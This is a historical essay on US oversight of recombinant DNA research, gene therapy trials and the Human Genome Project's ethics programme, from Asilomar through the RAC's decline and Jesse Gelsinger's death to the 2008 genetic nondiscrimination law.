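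Researchers could often use a weaker physical barrier if they paired it with a stronger biological one, or the reverse. "Shotgun" experiments, which insert random fragments of an organism's DNA into bacteria, needed strong barriers when the DNA came from monkeys or people, because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect humans. These experiments required either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain. Frog DNA required weaker barriers. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

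The NIH made these rules a condition of its grants and could withdraw money from an institution that broke them. *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (Institute of Medicine, 2014) notes that some officials in the NIH's parent department wanted formal regulations, but the department issued none. The NIH could therefore change the rules without a new law or full rule-making. From December 1978, anyone could propose an amendment. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open RAC meeting, where the committee discussed the comments and voted. An NIH official then made the final decision.

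Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, but a drug company that took no federal research money could ignore them. In January 1980 the NIH added a scheme for voluntary compliance, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees by 1983. Firms also asked the NIH to approve large-scale production of human insulin and growth hormone, though no federal law required them to. Some local governments went further. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel to study whether to allow the research. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions.

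### The evidence from Falmouth

In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether recombinant DNA could make the E. coli strain K-12 dangerous. They drew on decades of work with the strain, including attempts to make it colonise the gut and to give it genes that help other strains cause disease. To start an epidemic, a bacterium must survive in the gut, compete with the microbes already there, damage its host and spread to someone else. K-12 had lost much of this ability during some fifty years in laboratories. The specialists agreed that it was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it a pathogen.

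The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) includes a calculation of how quickly a natural strain of bacteria could displace an altered one. If the altered strain started as 90 per cent of the population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than the natural strain, it would fall to one cell in a million after 207 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour. Extra genes usually slow a bacterium's growth, but the NIH recognised exceptions, such as a gene for antibiotic resistance in a patient taking the antibiotic.

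The Falmouth conclusion covered only K-12, so the NIH held further meetings on animal viruses and plant diseases. But it applied to most experiments, and it came from specialists in infectious disease, who had less stake in relaxing the rules than the scientists doing the gene-splicing. Roy Curtiss, whose laboratory had built the first approved EK2 strain, also changed position. In 1974 he had circulated a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions than Berg's group proposed, but in April 1977 he sent the NIH director a letter setting out the evidence for relaxing the rules.

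Basic research gave another reason for reassurance. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal and plant genes contain stretches of DNA that the cell removes from its working copy before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random fragment of animal DNA is unlikely to produce a working animal protein in *E. coli*. Recombinant DNA experiments contributed to the discovery. The scientists at Asilomar had already recognized this difficulty, that they were most likely to learn whether their fears were justified from the very experiments they feared.

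### The polyoma experiments

NIH researchers directly tested one of the original fears, that bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, so that even a small hazard would show up. As a baseline, they first measured how infectious the virus's DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was about 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than whole virus particles. It could still infect mice at doses of a thousandth of a microgram or less, but mice that ate far larger amounts did not become infected.

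The team then spliced the complete polyoma genome into plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, and put these into a disabled strain of K-12. In a P4 laboratory, they fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none became infected. The purified recombinant DNA did not infect mice either, unless the researchers first cut the viral genome free of the plasmid. In companion experiments, they used a bacterial virus as the carrier and gave it two polyoma genomes joined end to end. An intact genome could break free from the joined pair, and some injected mice became infected, though far less readily than with polyoma virus itself.

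The virus's DNA was therefore much less dangerous in K-12 than in the virus itself, which scientists already handled routinely. The experiments covered only one virus and one kind of host, so they could not show what would happen with toxin genes or with organisms released into a field.

### The rules relax and the bills fail

The RAC began drafting changes in the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth meeting, and published a proposal in September. After more hearings and a second proposal, which the NIH mailed to over 2,500 people, the revised guidelines appeared on 22 December 1978. They lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. They also brought in more outsiders. The RAC, which had begun with 14 scientists, grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.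 Each institution's safety committee now had to include two people from outside the institution.

After that, the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it allowed most work with the K-12 strain of E. coli at the lowest level of containment, and in 1981 it exempted most such work from the guidelines. In 1982 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee considered making compliance voluntary but kept the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding. By the revision of 27 August 1982, many more experiments were exempt and fewer needed advance approval, though researchers still had to submit some to the NIH.

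The polyoma papers appeared in 1979, and the NIH did not adopt its formal plan for studying the risks until September of that year. The first relaxation of the rules was therefore based mainly on expert judgement and several years of work without an accident, while later ones also drew on experimental evidence.

Congress considered regulating recombinant DNA research by law. After Asilomar the scientists thought they had calmed the public, but newspapers ran scare headlines and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later, according to Time's *Doomsday* (1977). In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. Proposals would have turned the NIH's guidelines into regulations, extended them to private firms or given some of the NIH's authority to a national commission. More than 100 witnesses testified, but legislators disagreed about the provisions, and none of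 the bills reached the floor of either house.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. That June, 137 delegates at a research conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that year. Berg's *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, from early 1978, called the earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted" and cited more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. It also described progress towards insulin and other medical products, and warned of a costly bureaucracy.

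The people calling for looser rules thus had careers, and increasingly money, at stake. Bacteria made human insulin in 1978, and by 1980 magazines were writing about a gold rush. Commercial hopes may well have hastened the later relaxations. But the NIH loosened the rules furthest for E. coli K-12, where the evidence was strongest, and still required special review of work with toxin genes and of releases into the environment. If commercial hopes had been the main cause, firms' most valuable projects would probably have escaped review first, yet companies were still submitting large-scale insulin production to the RAC.

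If the bills had passed, rules based on the fears of 1977 might have been harder to revise. But the law could also have bound private companies, whose compliance was instead voluntary.

### Was the danger inflated?

The 1974 letter matched the evidence of its time. It said that the experiments might be hazardous, admitted how little its signers knew, and asked for a temporary delay. The newspapers' doomsday stories exaggerated the danger, since nobody had evidence that an epidemic was likely.

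The strictness of the 1976 guidelines is harder to judge, because some reassuring evidence already existed. At a meeting in January 1973, experts had found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, without any visible change in cancer rates. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb this.

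They also lacked the right expertise. When Anderson asked members of that group which of them had handled germs that could cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. If more infectious disease specialists had attended, the conference might have reached the Falmouth conclusion about K-12 two years earlier. This suggests that the rules for K-12 were stricter than the best available knowledge required, but it does not show the same for experiments with less familiar organisms.

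### Prudence, false alarm or too narrow a question

Berg later argued that the technology owed much of its success to scientists' early willingness to err on the side of caution. The pause slowed research only briefly, and a common set of rules then let it proceed. The National Library of Medicine agrees and adds that the scientists' conduct did much to ease public concern. The headlines and bills of 1977, however, suggest that it raised concern at first. Fredrickson asks critics not to judge the decision in hindsight, because neither the absence of accidents since 1975 nor the later benefits can show whether it was sensible when the scientists made it.

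Those who considered Asilomar a false alarm could point to real drawbacks. Many researchers had to wait for scarce high-containment laboratories, and the main restrictions lasted until the end of 1978. Talbot, an NIH official, concluded in 1983 that scientists had initially overestimated the hazards. But these drawbacks were mostly delays, which the NIH could end by changing the rules, whereas nobody could have recalled a harmful organism once it had spread. That difference justified starting cautiously, but it did not justify taking 18 months to act on the findings of the Falmouth meeting.

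Other critics thought the scientists had asked too narrow a question. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by setting aside biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, and asked for public participation before the pause ended. Participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it. Narrowing the agenda helped 150 people reach agreement in four days, and it suited those present, who knew far more about laboratories than about weapons policy or medical ethics. It also meant the guidelines covered how to do the experiments safely but barely addressed who should decide what the technology was for.

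Some of the neglected questions came up again later, when laboratory safety had become less contentious and the RAC turned to trials of gene therapy in people. Critics also complained that US policy on agricultural biotechnology neglected social questions. Wolt and Wolf (2018), in *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, report that a 1992 federal policy told agencies to regulate only risks that were "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote". Critics said this left citizens little chance to discuss whether the risks were acceptable. Wolt and Wolf reply that environmental law also requires agencies to consider social effects when these are linked to environmental ones.

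In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary conference, The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Besides laboratory safety, they discussed biological weapons, artificial intelligence, the release of engineered organisms and "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in every known organism. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists had warned that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and had urged researchers not to create them. As in 1974, scientists were asking colleagues to hold back before anyone had come to harm. But the NIH could relax its rules largely because bacteriologists had decades of experience with K-12 and could test it in mice. Nobody has experience with mirror bacteria, and testing one would require creating the organism the scientists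 had warned about.

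## Gene therapy, 1984–2026: public review cut back, restored and abolished

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. Researchers usually deliver it in a vector, most often a virus disabled so that it can enter cells but not multiply. In the early 1980s, as worries about escaping bacteria faded, officials began to ask who should oversee the first attempts on patients. One American researcher had already tried it in 1980, going to Italy and Israel to avoid the RAC. The attempt failed, and the NIH barred the researcher from further funding.

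### Questions ready before the first trial

In 1982 a presidential commission on medical ethics recommended that the NIH extend its oversight from laboratory hazards to human gene therapy. Two years later the NIH created a subcommittee of the RAC to do this, chaired by the ethicist LeRoy Walters. The subcommittee's 1985 guide, "Points to Consider", contained more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for anyone proposing a trial, according to the Institute of Medicine. In 1988 the RAC approved its first experiment on patients, in which researchers used a gene only to mark cells so that they could track them, and treatment began in 1990.

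The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, also reviewed each trial and had the legal power to stop it. The FDA had to keep the information companies gave it confidential, but the RAC had to meet in public and let outsiders speak. Each hospital or university also had two kinds of local board, one for patients' rights and one for biological safety, which met in private like the FDA.

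The open meetings had practical uses. In trials for cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, a vector made from adenovirus (a common cause of colds) had inflamed patients' lungs. The RAC discussed the reports publicly. Philip Noguchi of the FDA later told the committee that without this disclosure, the FDA could not easily have persuaded other teams to adjust their doses and would have had to halt their trials. Since the first report of inflammation, researchers had given similar vectors to 35 patients without ill effects.

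### Oversold, and ready for less review

By June 1995 the RAC had approved 106 trials, and 597 people had taken part. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy research, and industry was spending more. Many of the new proposals closely resembled old ones, and the committee struggled to keep up. BioCentury's *Pending RAC changes* (1994) reported that a national task force on AIDS drugs had urged the government to merge the RAC's review with the FDA's. *Zooming Through Review*, by the journalist Kathryn Brown, described pressure from researchers who wanted faster decisions. In March 1995 the RAC voted to stop reviewing trials that raised no new issues, and from July the FDA reviewed those trials without the RAC.

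Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, had meanwhile asked a panel whether the agency's money was well spent. Orkin and Motulsky (1995), in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, reported on 7 December that no trial had yet definitively shown a benefit to patients. Every available vector had shortcomings, and researchers understood too little about how vectors interact with the body. Only a minority of the trials could yield useful basic information. Yet investigators and their sponsors had oversold their results, leading the public to think the field was far more advanced than it was. The panel worried that people with cystic fibrosis might neglect their lung care while they waited for a cure, and that couples might base decisions about having children on treatments that did not exist.

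The NIH panel's criticism is unusually good evidence of inflated expectations, because the panel compared the promises with what scientists knew at the time. Its members were also sympathetic to gene therapy, and unanimously thought it had extraordinary long-term potential. Some people in industry accepted the criticism. Kathryn Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* quotes Alan Smith of the biotechnology company Genzyme, who agreed that hype did not help but added that "part of running a business is getting funded".

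The RAC debated its own future at a meeting that ended two days before the panel reported. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (1995) record that Rochelle Hirschhorn, a member, thought its discussions helped balance the hype in the media. Another member, Robert Erickson, threatened to resign if the committee lost its power to approve trials. It voted 16 to 0 to keep that power over novel trials. But Arno Motulsky, also a member, said the RAC should be disbanded, even though he co-chaired the panel on overselling. He thought it had too few scientists to judge such varied research, and that its public members concentrated on patient consent, which other bodies already handled. He wanted gene therapy to face the same scientific scrutiny as the rest of medicine.

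Varmus proposed to abolish the RAC in July 1996. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), the notice announcing the plan, gave several reasons. Trials around the world had enrolled more than 1,000 patients, and the harms to health and the environment that people first feared had not appeared. The FDA had the legal authority to approve trials and had built up its own gene therapy division, so the NIH was duplicating its work. The notice also cited the RAC's light caseload, although officials had cut that caseload a year earlier because it was too heavy. Only six of the 36 proposals submitted since July 1995 had needed the RAC's attention, and the NIH had cancelled two meetings for lack of business.

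Of the 61 written comments that addressed the abolition, 41 opposed it, including all ten from patient and consumer groups. Comments on the power to approve trials were almost evenly split, with 24 for keeping it and 23 against, including all 11 from industry. In November the NIH published a compromise under the same title, *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). The RAC would continue with 15 members instead of 25 and would discuss novel trials without approving them. The change took effect in October 1997, according to the Federal Register (1999).

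The NIH stopped approving trials partly to keep its name from feeding the hype, so it would be too simple to say that hype loosened the rules. Varmus worried that when the NIH approved a trial as safe, people took this as an endorsement of its science, even if the trial was badly designed. But the NIH also justified the change by saying that the field had matured, seven months after its own panel had found significant problems in every basic aspect of the field. The two judgements are compatible only if "mature" means that nobody had yet noticed serious harm. If 597 people take part and none dies of the treatment, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of death is below about one in 200. Even that figure combines many vectors, doses and diseases, and very few of those people had received a large dose of adenovirus in the liver.

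### The Pennsylvania protocol

At the same December 1995 meeting, the RAC considered such a trial. Mark Batshaw and James Wilson of the University of Pennsylvania wanted to treat a deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body remove the ammonia it makes from protein. Boys born without the enzyme usually die within weeks. People with a partial deficiency can often live fairly normally on a low-protein diet and medicines, though a sudden rise in ammonia can kill them.

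The researchers planned to give 18 adults with partial OTC deficiency an adenovirus carrying a working OTC gene. They would treat three people at a time and raise the dose for each new group if no toxicity appeared. The trial tested safety and offered the volunteers little lasting benefit, since the gene would work for only about two months and the immune system would probably then block a second dose.

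Several members disliked the plan. Erickson pointed out that the vector had damaged baboons' livers, raising the level of liver enzymes in their blood twelvefold, a sign of dying cells. Similar damage could set off a crisis in people whose livers already lacked OTC. Stephen Straus found it hard to justify the risk to relatively healthy volunteers. Wilson told the committee that a monkey had died within two days of receiving the highest dose of an earlier version of the vector, but that the new version did less damage and the trial would begin far below any dose that had harmed animals.

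Members also discussed whether the first patients should be dying babies, who had more to gain. Batshaw thought it more ethical to start with adults, who could decide for themselves. Hirschhorn replied that a mother is under more pressure when her child is sick than when she is ill herself. Some of the likely volunteers were mothers who had lost sons to the disease. Kathleen McGraw warned the researchers not to "oversell" the study when they advertised it in a patients' newsletter, because people might commit themselves emotionally before they had heard the risks.

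The researchers' answers satisfied most of the committee, including Erickson, who proposed approval. Members set several conditions, including that the researchers inject the virus into a vein instead of through a tube threaded into the artery that feeds the liver. The vote was 12 to 1, with four abstentions.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of the deficiency, which he controlled with diet and pills. On 13 September 1999 he was the last person to receive the vector, at the highest dose. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later. A RAC report, *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002), noted that he had not been gravely ill when he enrolled and that his disease was unlikely to have killed him. Officials presumed his death was the first caused by gene transfer itself.

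At a symposium that December, scientists could not pinpoint the cause of Gelsinger's death, and BioCentury's *Clues, hints, implications* (1999) reported no evidence that the researchers had seriously violated their protocol. In January 2000, the FDA halted the institute's trials after its inspectors found a series of failures. Several earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the team should have stopped and consulted the agency. Gelsinger's ammonia had been above the protocol's limit shortly before treatment, and the consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died in related experiments. The researchers disputed the allegations, and in 2005 the university and a partner hospital paid about $500,000 each to settle them without admitting fault.

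Wilson had also founded a gene therapy company, Genovo, and was a consultant to it. Genovo helped pay for his institute, and he and the university held shares in the company. Nobody has shown that this money changed a particular decision about Gelsinger. But Orkin and Motulsky had warned in 1995 that ties to companies could undermine researchers' objectivity, and that firms might use premature trials to attract investors.

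Other teams had failed to report problems too. The NIH required researchers to tell it immediately of any serious adverse event, meaning a death or grave illness during a trial, whether or not the treatment was to blame. After Gelsinger died, the NIH wrote to about 70 investigators who used similar methods. They sent in 691 reports, only 39 of which it had received promptly. Most gene therapy patients were already very ill, so many of these events probably had nothing to do with the vectors, but the RAC could not look for patterns in reports it never saw. Some sponsors had also marked reports as confidential. The RAC had objected to this at a meeting on 2–3 September, less than two weeks before Gelsinger's treatment.

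A working group reported in the NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) that the RAC publicly reviewed only about 10 per cent of protocols, and that researchers could enrol patients before the committee had discussed a trial. The group recommended that nobody enter a trial until the RAC had finished its review, and the NIH changed its rules accordingly later that year. The NIH and FDA also agreed to coordinate their reporting requirements, and later built a public database of trials and adverse events.

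The reforms did not restore the RAC's power to approve or reject a trial. When the working group pressed the committee's members on this, their main concern was that discussion come before the first patient. The new timing still gave the RAC some influence, because researchers had to wait for its advice and explain publicly if they did not follow it.

### Could the RAC have prevented the death?

The RAC reviewed the Pennsylvania trial at length and in public in 1995, two years before the NIH weakened the committee and four years before Gelsinger died. At the time, it still had the power to reject the trial. Its members identified the danger to the liver and doubted whether healthy volunteers should face it, but they approved the trial anyway. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) notes that the later violations occurred despite this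 review, and that the committee had not known of them. Reviewing more protocols in the same way would not have prevented Gelsinger's death.

The weakening may have mattered more after the approval. The team delivered the virus through the liver's artery, the route that the RAC had asked it to abandon. The FDA had agreed to the change, but nobody told the RAC. The change was probably not decisive, since Wilson's animal studies had found no difference in toxicity between the two routes, but it shows how little the committee knew about a trial it had approved.

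If the earlier liver reactions had been reported and the RAC had discussed them in public, as it had the inflamed lungs of the cystic fibrosis patients, someone might have stopped the trial before it reached its highest dose. The duty to report had remained in force throughout, but researchers ignored it. The NIH working group suspected that taking away the RAC's authority had led researchers to think its recommendations were unimportant. That is plausible, though the group had no evidence that the Pennsylvania team had reasoned this way. The FDA, which had gained authority from the changes, did not catch the problem in time either.

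### From public review to none

Gelsinger's death and its aftermath discouraged investment for years, but researchers designed safer vectors and treatments began to work. In 2013 the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether gene therapy still needed special review. The RAC was then selecting about 20 per cent of protocols for public discussion. The institute's committee started from the principle that regulators should lighten a burden if they can without endangering patients. It concluded that the FDA and local boards could oversee most trials adequately, and that the RAC should discuss only the truly novel ones.

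The NIH adopted this advice in 2016. Under the new rules, described by Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, a local board could refer a trial to the RAC on any of three grounds:

- the trial posed an unknown risk;
- its supporting data came from an animal or laboratory model of unknown value;
- little was known about the toxicity of its delivery method.

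The NIH's director could also send the RAC a trial that raised significant scientific, social or ethical concerns. Only about 1 per cent of protocols went to public review. One reason may be that a local board had to request extra scrutiny of a trial its own institution wanted to run. Novel trials could still be selected, as in June 2016, when the RAC publicly discussed the first proposed trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

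In 2018 the heads of the NIH and FDA proposed ending the review of individual trials altogether, and the NIH did so in April 2019. It replaced the RAC with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which discussed emerging technologies in general. NExTRAC met about twice a year, and its subjects included gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population, and devices that interact with the brain. After NExTRAC studied gene drives, the NIH revised its research guidelines to cover them.

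In May 2025 officials told NExTRAC's members that the government was closing the committee to improve efficiency. At the last meeting, on 29 September, the NIH's director said that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues", but it was not clear what these would be. The stages of this decline had different causes. The 2016 and 2019 decisions followed an independent study and years of experience with trials. The 2025 closure came after a change of government and was part of wider cuts to advisory committees, and no new finding about the risks of biotechnology prompted it.

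### New deaths and more flexible rules

Adeno-associated virus (AAV), which is not known to cause disease, has since replaced adenovirus in many treatments for inherited disorders. It is generally safer, but very large doses can injure the liver and other organs. Wechsler (2021), in *FDA Grapples with the Promise and Perils of Gene Therapy*, reported that several deaths and other safety problems had led the FDA to convene its outside advisers that September. The advisers noted that animal tests predict the risks of viral vectors poorly, a difficulty the RAC had also faced in 1995. They called for clearer standards and longer monitoring of patients, but did not recommend specific limits.

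In 2025 two teenage boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, Sarepta's AAV-based gene therapy. Both had lost the ability to walk. The FDA had extended its approval to such patients in 2024, when Peter Marks, the head of its biologics centre, overruled staff reviewers who thought the evidence of benefit was too weak. A large trial in boys who could still walk had missed its main goal. Marks's confidence in the treatment did affect who received it. After the deaths the FDA asked Sarepta to pause shipments, and in November 2025 it limited the drug to patients who can walk and added the agency's strongest warning. The RAC could not have prevented these deaths, even with its full powers, because it reviewed early trials and had no part in approving products.

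In January 2026 the FDA announced more flexible requirements for cell and gene therapies, intended to bring research into clinical use more efficiently. The case for flexibility is serious because many inherited diseases affect only a handful of patients, who may die while a company gathers the evidence regulators expect of a drug for a common disease. But the announcement came within a year of the Elevidys deaths, and the NIH no longer had a committee that could question such a change in public.

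### Was the extra review redundant?

Eisenman, Debold and Riddle (2021), in *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research*, regard the FDA's larger role as a logical step for a maturing field. The FDA licensed its first gene therapy product, a modified herpes virus for skin cancer, in 2015 and had approved dozens of cell and gene therapies by the end of 2025. The number of applications to begin trials set a record every year from 2017 to 2019. A committee that met four times a year could not have reviewed so many trials carefully, and most of them no longer raised new questions. The three have a commercial interest in the present system because they work for Advarra, a company that runs local biosafety boards for a fee. The share of biosafety boards run by outside firms rose from 35 to 60 per cent between 2019 and 2021. But the Institute of Medicine, which had no commercial interest, had reached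 much the same conclusion about routine trials.

Critics reply that the FDA has a different job. It judges whether a product is safe and effective, and has no mandate to decide whether society should want a technique. Local boards have little capacity for such questions. The FDA's advisers sometimes meet in public, as they did over AAV, but they discuss the questions the FDA gives them. Gostin chaired the Institute of Medicine committee that recommended cutting back the RAC, yet he and Finch now want the government to revive NExTRAC in a better form or replace it. They argue that such an advisory body is unlikely to slow anything down, because no treatment has to wait for its permission. The critics' reply is a good answer to the charge of redundancy, which applied to the review of individual trials and had little force against NExTRAC, because it didn't review them.

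But NExTRAC did not do this job especially well. Cargill, a legal scholar whose article Finch and Gostin discuss, uses xenotransplantation as a test case. NExTRAC listed it as a possible subject at its first meeting, in December 2019, but did not take it up in the years when surgeons began putting pig organs into living patients. Finch and Gostin blame the committee's structure and small budget, and doubt that the government will soon pay for anything better.

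## The human genome, 1990–2026: laws against predicted harms and gaps in the control of tests

In October 1990, weeks after doctors treated the first patient in an approved gene therapy trial, the US government formally began the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Its American sponsors, the NIH and the Department of Energy, expected to spend 15 years and about $3 billion on it. People feared the harms that would come later, when employers, insurers and patients learned what the genes meant. They did not expect sequencing itself to injure anyone, as a reactor or a virus might.

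### The promised visit to the doctor

Admirers called the Human Genome Project biology's "holy grail", according to Hanna (1995), a policy consultant who reviewed its ethics programme. The promises became more specific as the work advanced. In a 1999 lecture, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's share of the project, imagined a 23-year-old smoker visiting a doctor in 2010. In his example, genetic tests show that the man has raised risks of heart disease, colon cancer and lung cancer, and he changes his habits as a result.

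On 26 June 2000, when scientists announced a draft of the human genome sequence, President Clinton said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". In the same speech he called for a guarantee that nobody would use genetic information to stigmatise or discriminate against people. Both the hope and the worry assumed that genes reveal much of a person's future.

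By 2010 the science had advanced greatly, but the smoker's visit was still imaginary. Nina Paynter and colleagues in Boston had followed about 19,000 women for some 12 years and combined 101 genetic variants that earlier studies linked to heart disease into a single score. The score did not improve their predictions once they accounted for ordinary risk factors, and they learned more by asking the women about their family history.

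In February 2011 a medical geneticist, a bioethicist, a psychologist and a health lawyer jointly warned that exaggerated claims were creating a bubble in genomics. They noted that most variants linked to common diseases change a person's risk only slightly. Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, affects about one person in 1,000 over a lifetime, so a person whose test shows double the average risk still has only a one in 500 chance of getting it. Heart disease is so common that advice to exercise and stop smoking is good whatever the test shows. The four critics found little evidence that genetic results change people's habits. If they did, people told that their risk was below average might take less care of themselves, and about as many people would get that result as would learn that their risk was above average.

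The critics blamed the exaggeration on researchers who wanted grants and fame, companies that wanted customers, governments that wanted economic growth, and journalists who wanted a story. They still expected genomics to help early on with diagnosing single-gene disorders and matching a few drugs to patients, but they expected the other benefits to take decades.

Events since 2011 have mostly followed that forecast. Sequencing a human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and now costs a few hundred dollars. Families who once spent years seeking a diagnosis for a sick child now often get one from sequencing, and doctors choose some cancer drugs based on the tumour's mutations. In 2019, thirty years after researchers found the cystic fibrosis gene, the FDA approved a drug combination that corrects the underlying defect in about 90 per cent of people with the disease. Scores that add up the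 small effects of many thousands of variants predict common diseases better than they did in 2010, but few doctors use them routinely for healthy patients.

The promise for 2010 went beyond the evidence available when it was made. *Through the Lens of the Sequence* (2001), a commentary published within a year of Clinton's speech, noted that scientists knew little about which genes contribute to complex diseases, and that they understood far more about how genes cause disease than about how to prevent or treat it.

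### A share of the budget for ethics

The project's leaders prepared for the social problems before they had sequenced much of the genome. On 1 October 1988 a reporter at a press conference asked James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and first head of the NIH's genome office, about the ethical issues. In reply, Watson committed 3 to 5 per cent of the budget to studying them. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, recalls that this surprised Congress as much as biologists. It led to a research programme on ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI. A senior NIH official objected to subsidising "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson answered that the matter was already public, and the official asked why anyone would want to publicise it further.

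In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum share of the NIH genome centre's budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of its work. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the research programme's annual budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $23 million in 2021. The programme has funded studies of privacy, the history of eugenics, people's reactions to test results, and employers' and insurers' use of genetic information. Governments in Canada, Europe and South Korea set up similar programmes, and US nanotechnology officials later borrowed the idea.

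After scientists found the cystic fibrosis gene, companies could offer a test for carriers, healthy people with one faulty copy who may pass it on. In 1991 the programme gave eight research institutions a total of $1 million to study how to offer such tests without causing distress or stigma. Hanna thought the studies set a valuable precedent, because clinical researchers usually measured only medical safety and accuracy. But she thought they came too late to affect policy. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and more sensitive, and most of the argument about using it had died down before the researchers reported their results.

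### Could the project pay its own critics?

Watson's motives are in dispute. The law professor Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group of outside advisers in 1995 and early 1996, reported hearing Watson say that the aim had been a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had left after a quarrel with the genome centre, so her account needs some caution. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." But people who worked closely with him told Hanna that he sincerely thought the issues too important to leave to scientists. According to one member of the working group, Watson had also insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist sceptical of the whole project.

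Critics doubted that researchers could judge a project that paid them. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that housing the programme inside the project ruled out truly independent criticism. He also thought the programme studied the later social effects of genome research at the expense of steering the research itself.

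Juengst, who ran the NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, gave the fullest defence. Researchers chose their own topics and other scholars judged their proposals, so officials had little control over the conclusions. Some grantees criticised their sponsor. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, for instance, wrote a critical analysis of the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. A geneticist told Juengst that ELSI was the only federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it". But Juengst admitted that the programme took the value of genome research for granted. It could not fund a discussion of whether the $3 billion would do more good elsewhere, a question close to the one the four critics raised in 2011.

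Hanna objected instead that the scholars, even if they were independent, had no authority over policy and no clear way of reaching the people who made it. Their results appeared in academic journals that few legislators read. The first research grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight white men at universities and policy institutes. Juengst replied that the programme influenced policy through many informal routes. In 1991 its working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, whether the new disability law protected people with worrying genetic results. The commission at first said it did not, but had changed its position by 1995. A task force on insurance also sent its recommendations to the White House, where they went into President Clinton's unsuccessful health reform bill.

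The limits became clear when the advisers tried to act more like an independent commission. In 1996 Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed their plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in protest over what she considered interference with the group's budget and public statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". An outside review then recommended moving policy questions to a new committee in the health department, and the remaining members resigned. Dolan and colleagues point out that this can be read as getting rid of an inconvenient group or as moving its work to more suitable bodies, since several later committees did take up genetic policy.

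The critics' fear that money would silence scholars therefore seems exaggerated, but they were right that the programme could not restrain the project. The RAC, for all its weaknesses, once had the power to reject a gene therapy trial, whereas scientists could sequence genes and companies could sell tests without waiting for an ELSI study. Thomas Murray, a member of the working group, had warned in 1992 that the public must not be misled about what ELSI could do, "lest it let down its guard".

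### Thirteen years to a discrimination law

The most prominent fear was that insurers would refuse people with genes linked to disease and employers would dismiss them. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* traces the resulting law to a 1995 bill on health insurance. Members introduced versions of the bill in every Congress after that and later extended it to employment. In 2008 the House passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act by 414 votes to 1, the Senate passed it unanimously, and President George W. Bush signed it on 21 May.

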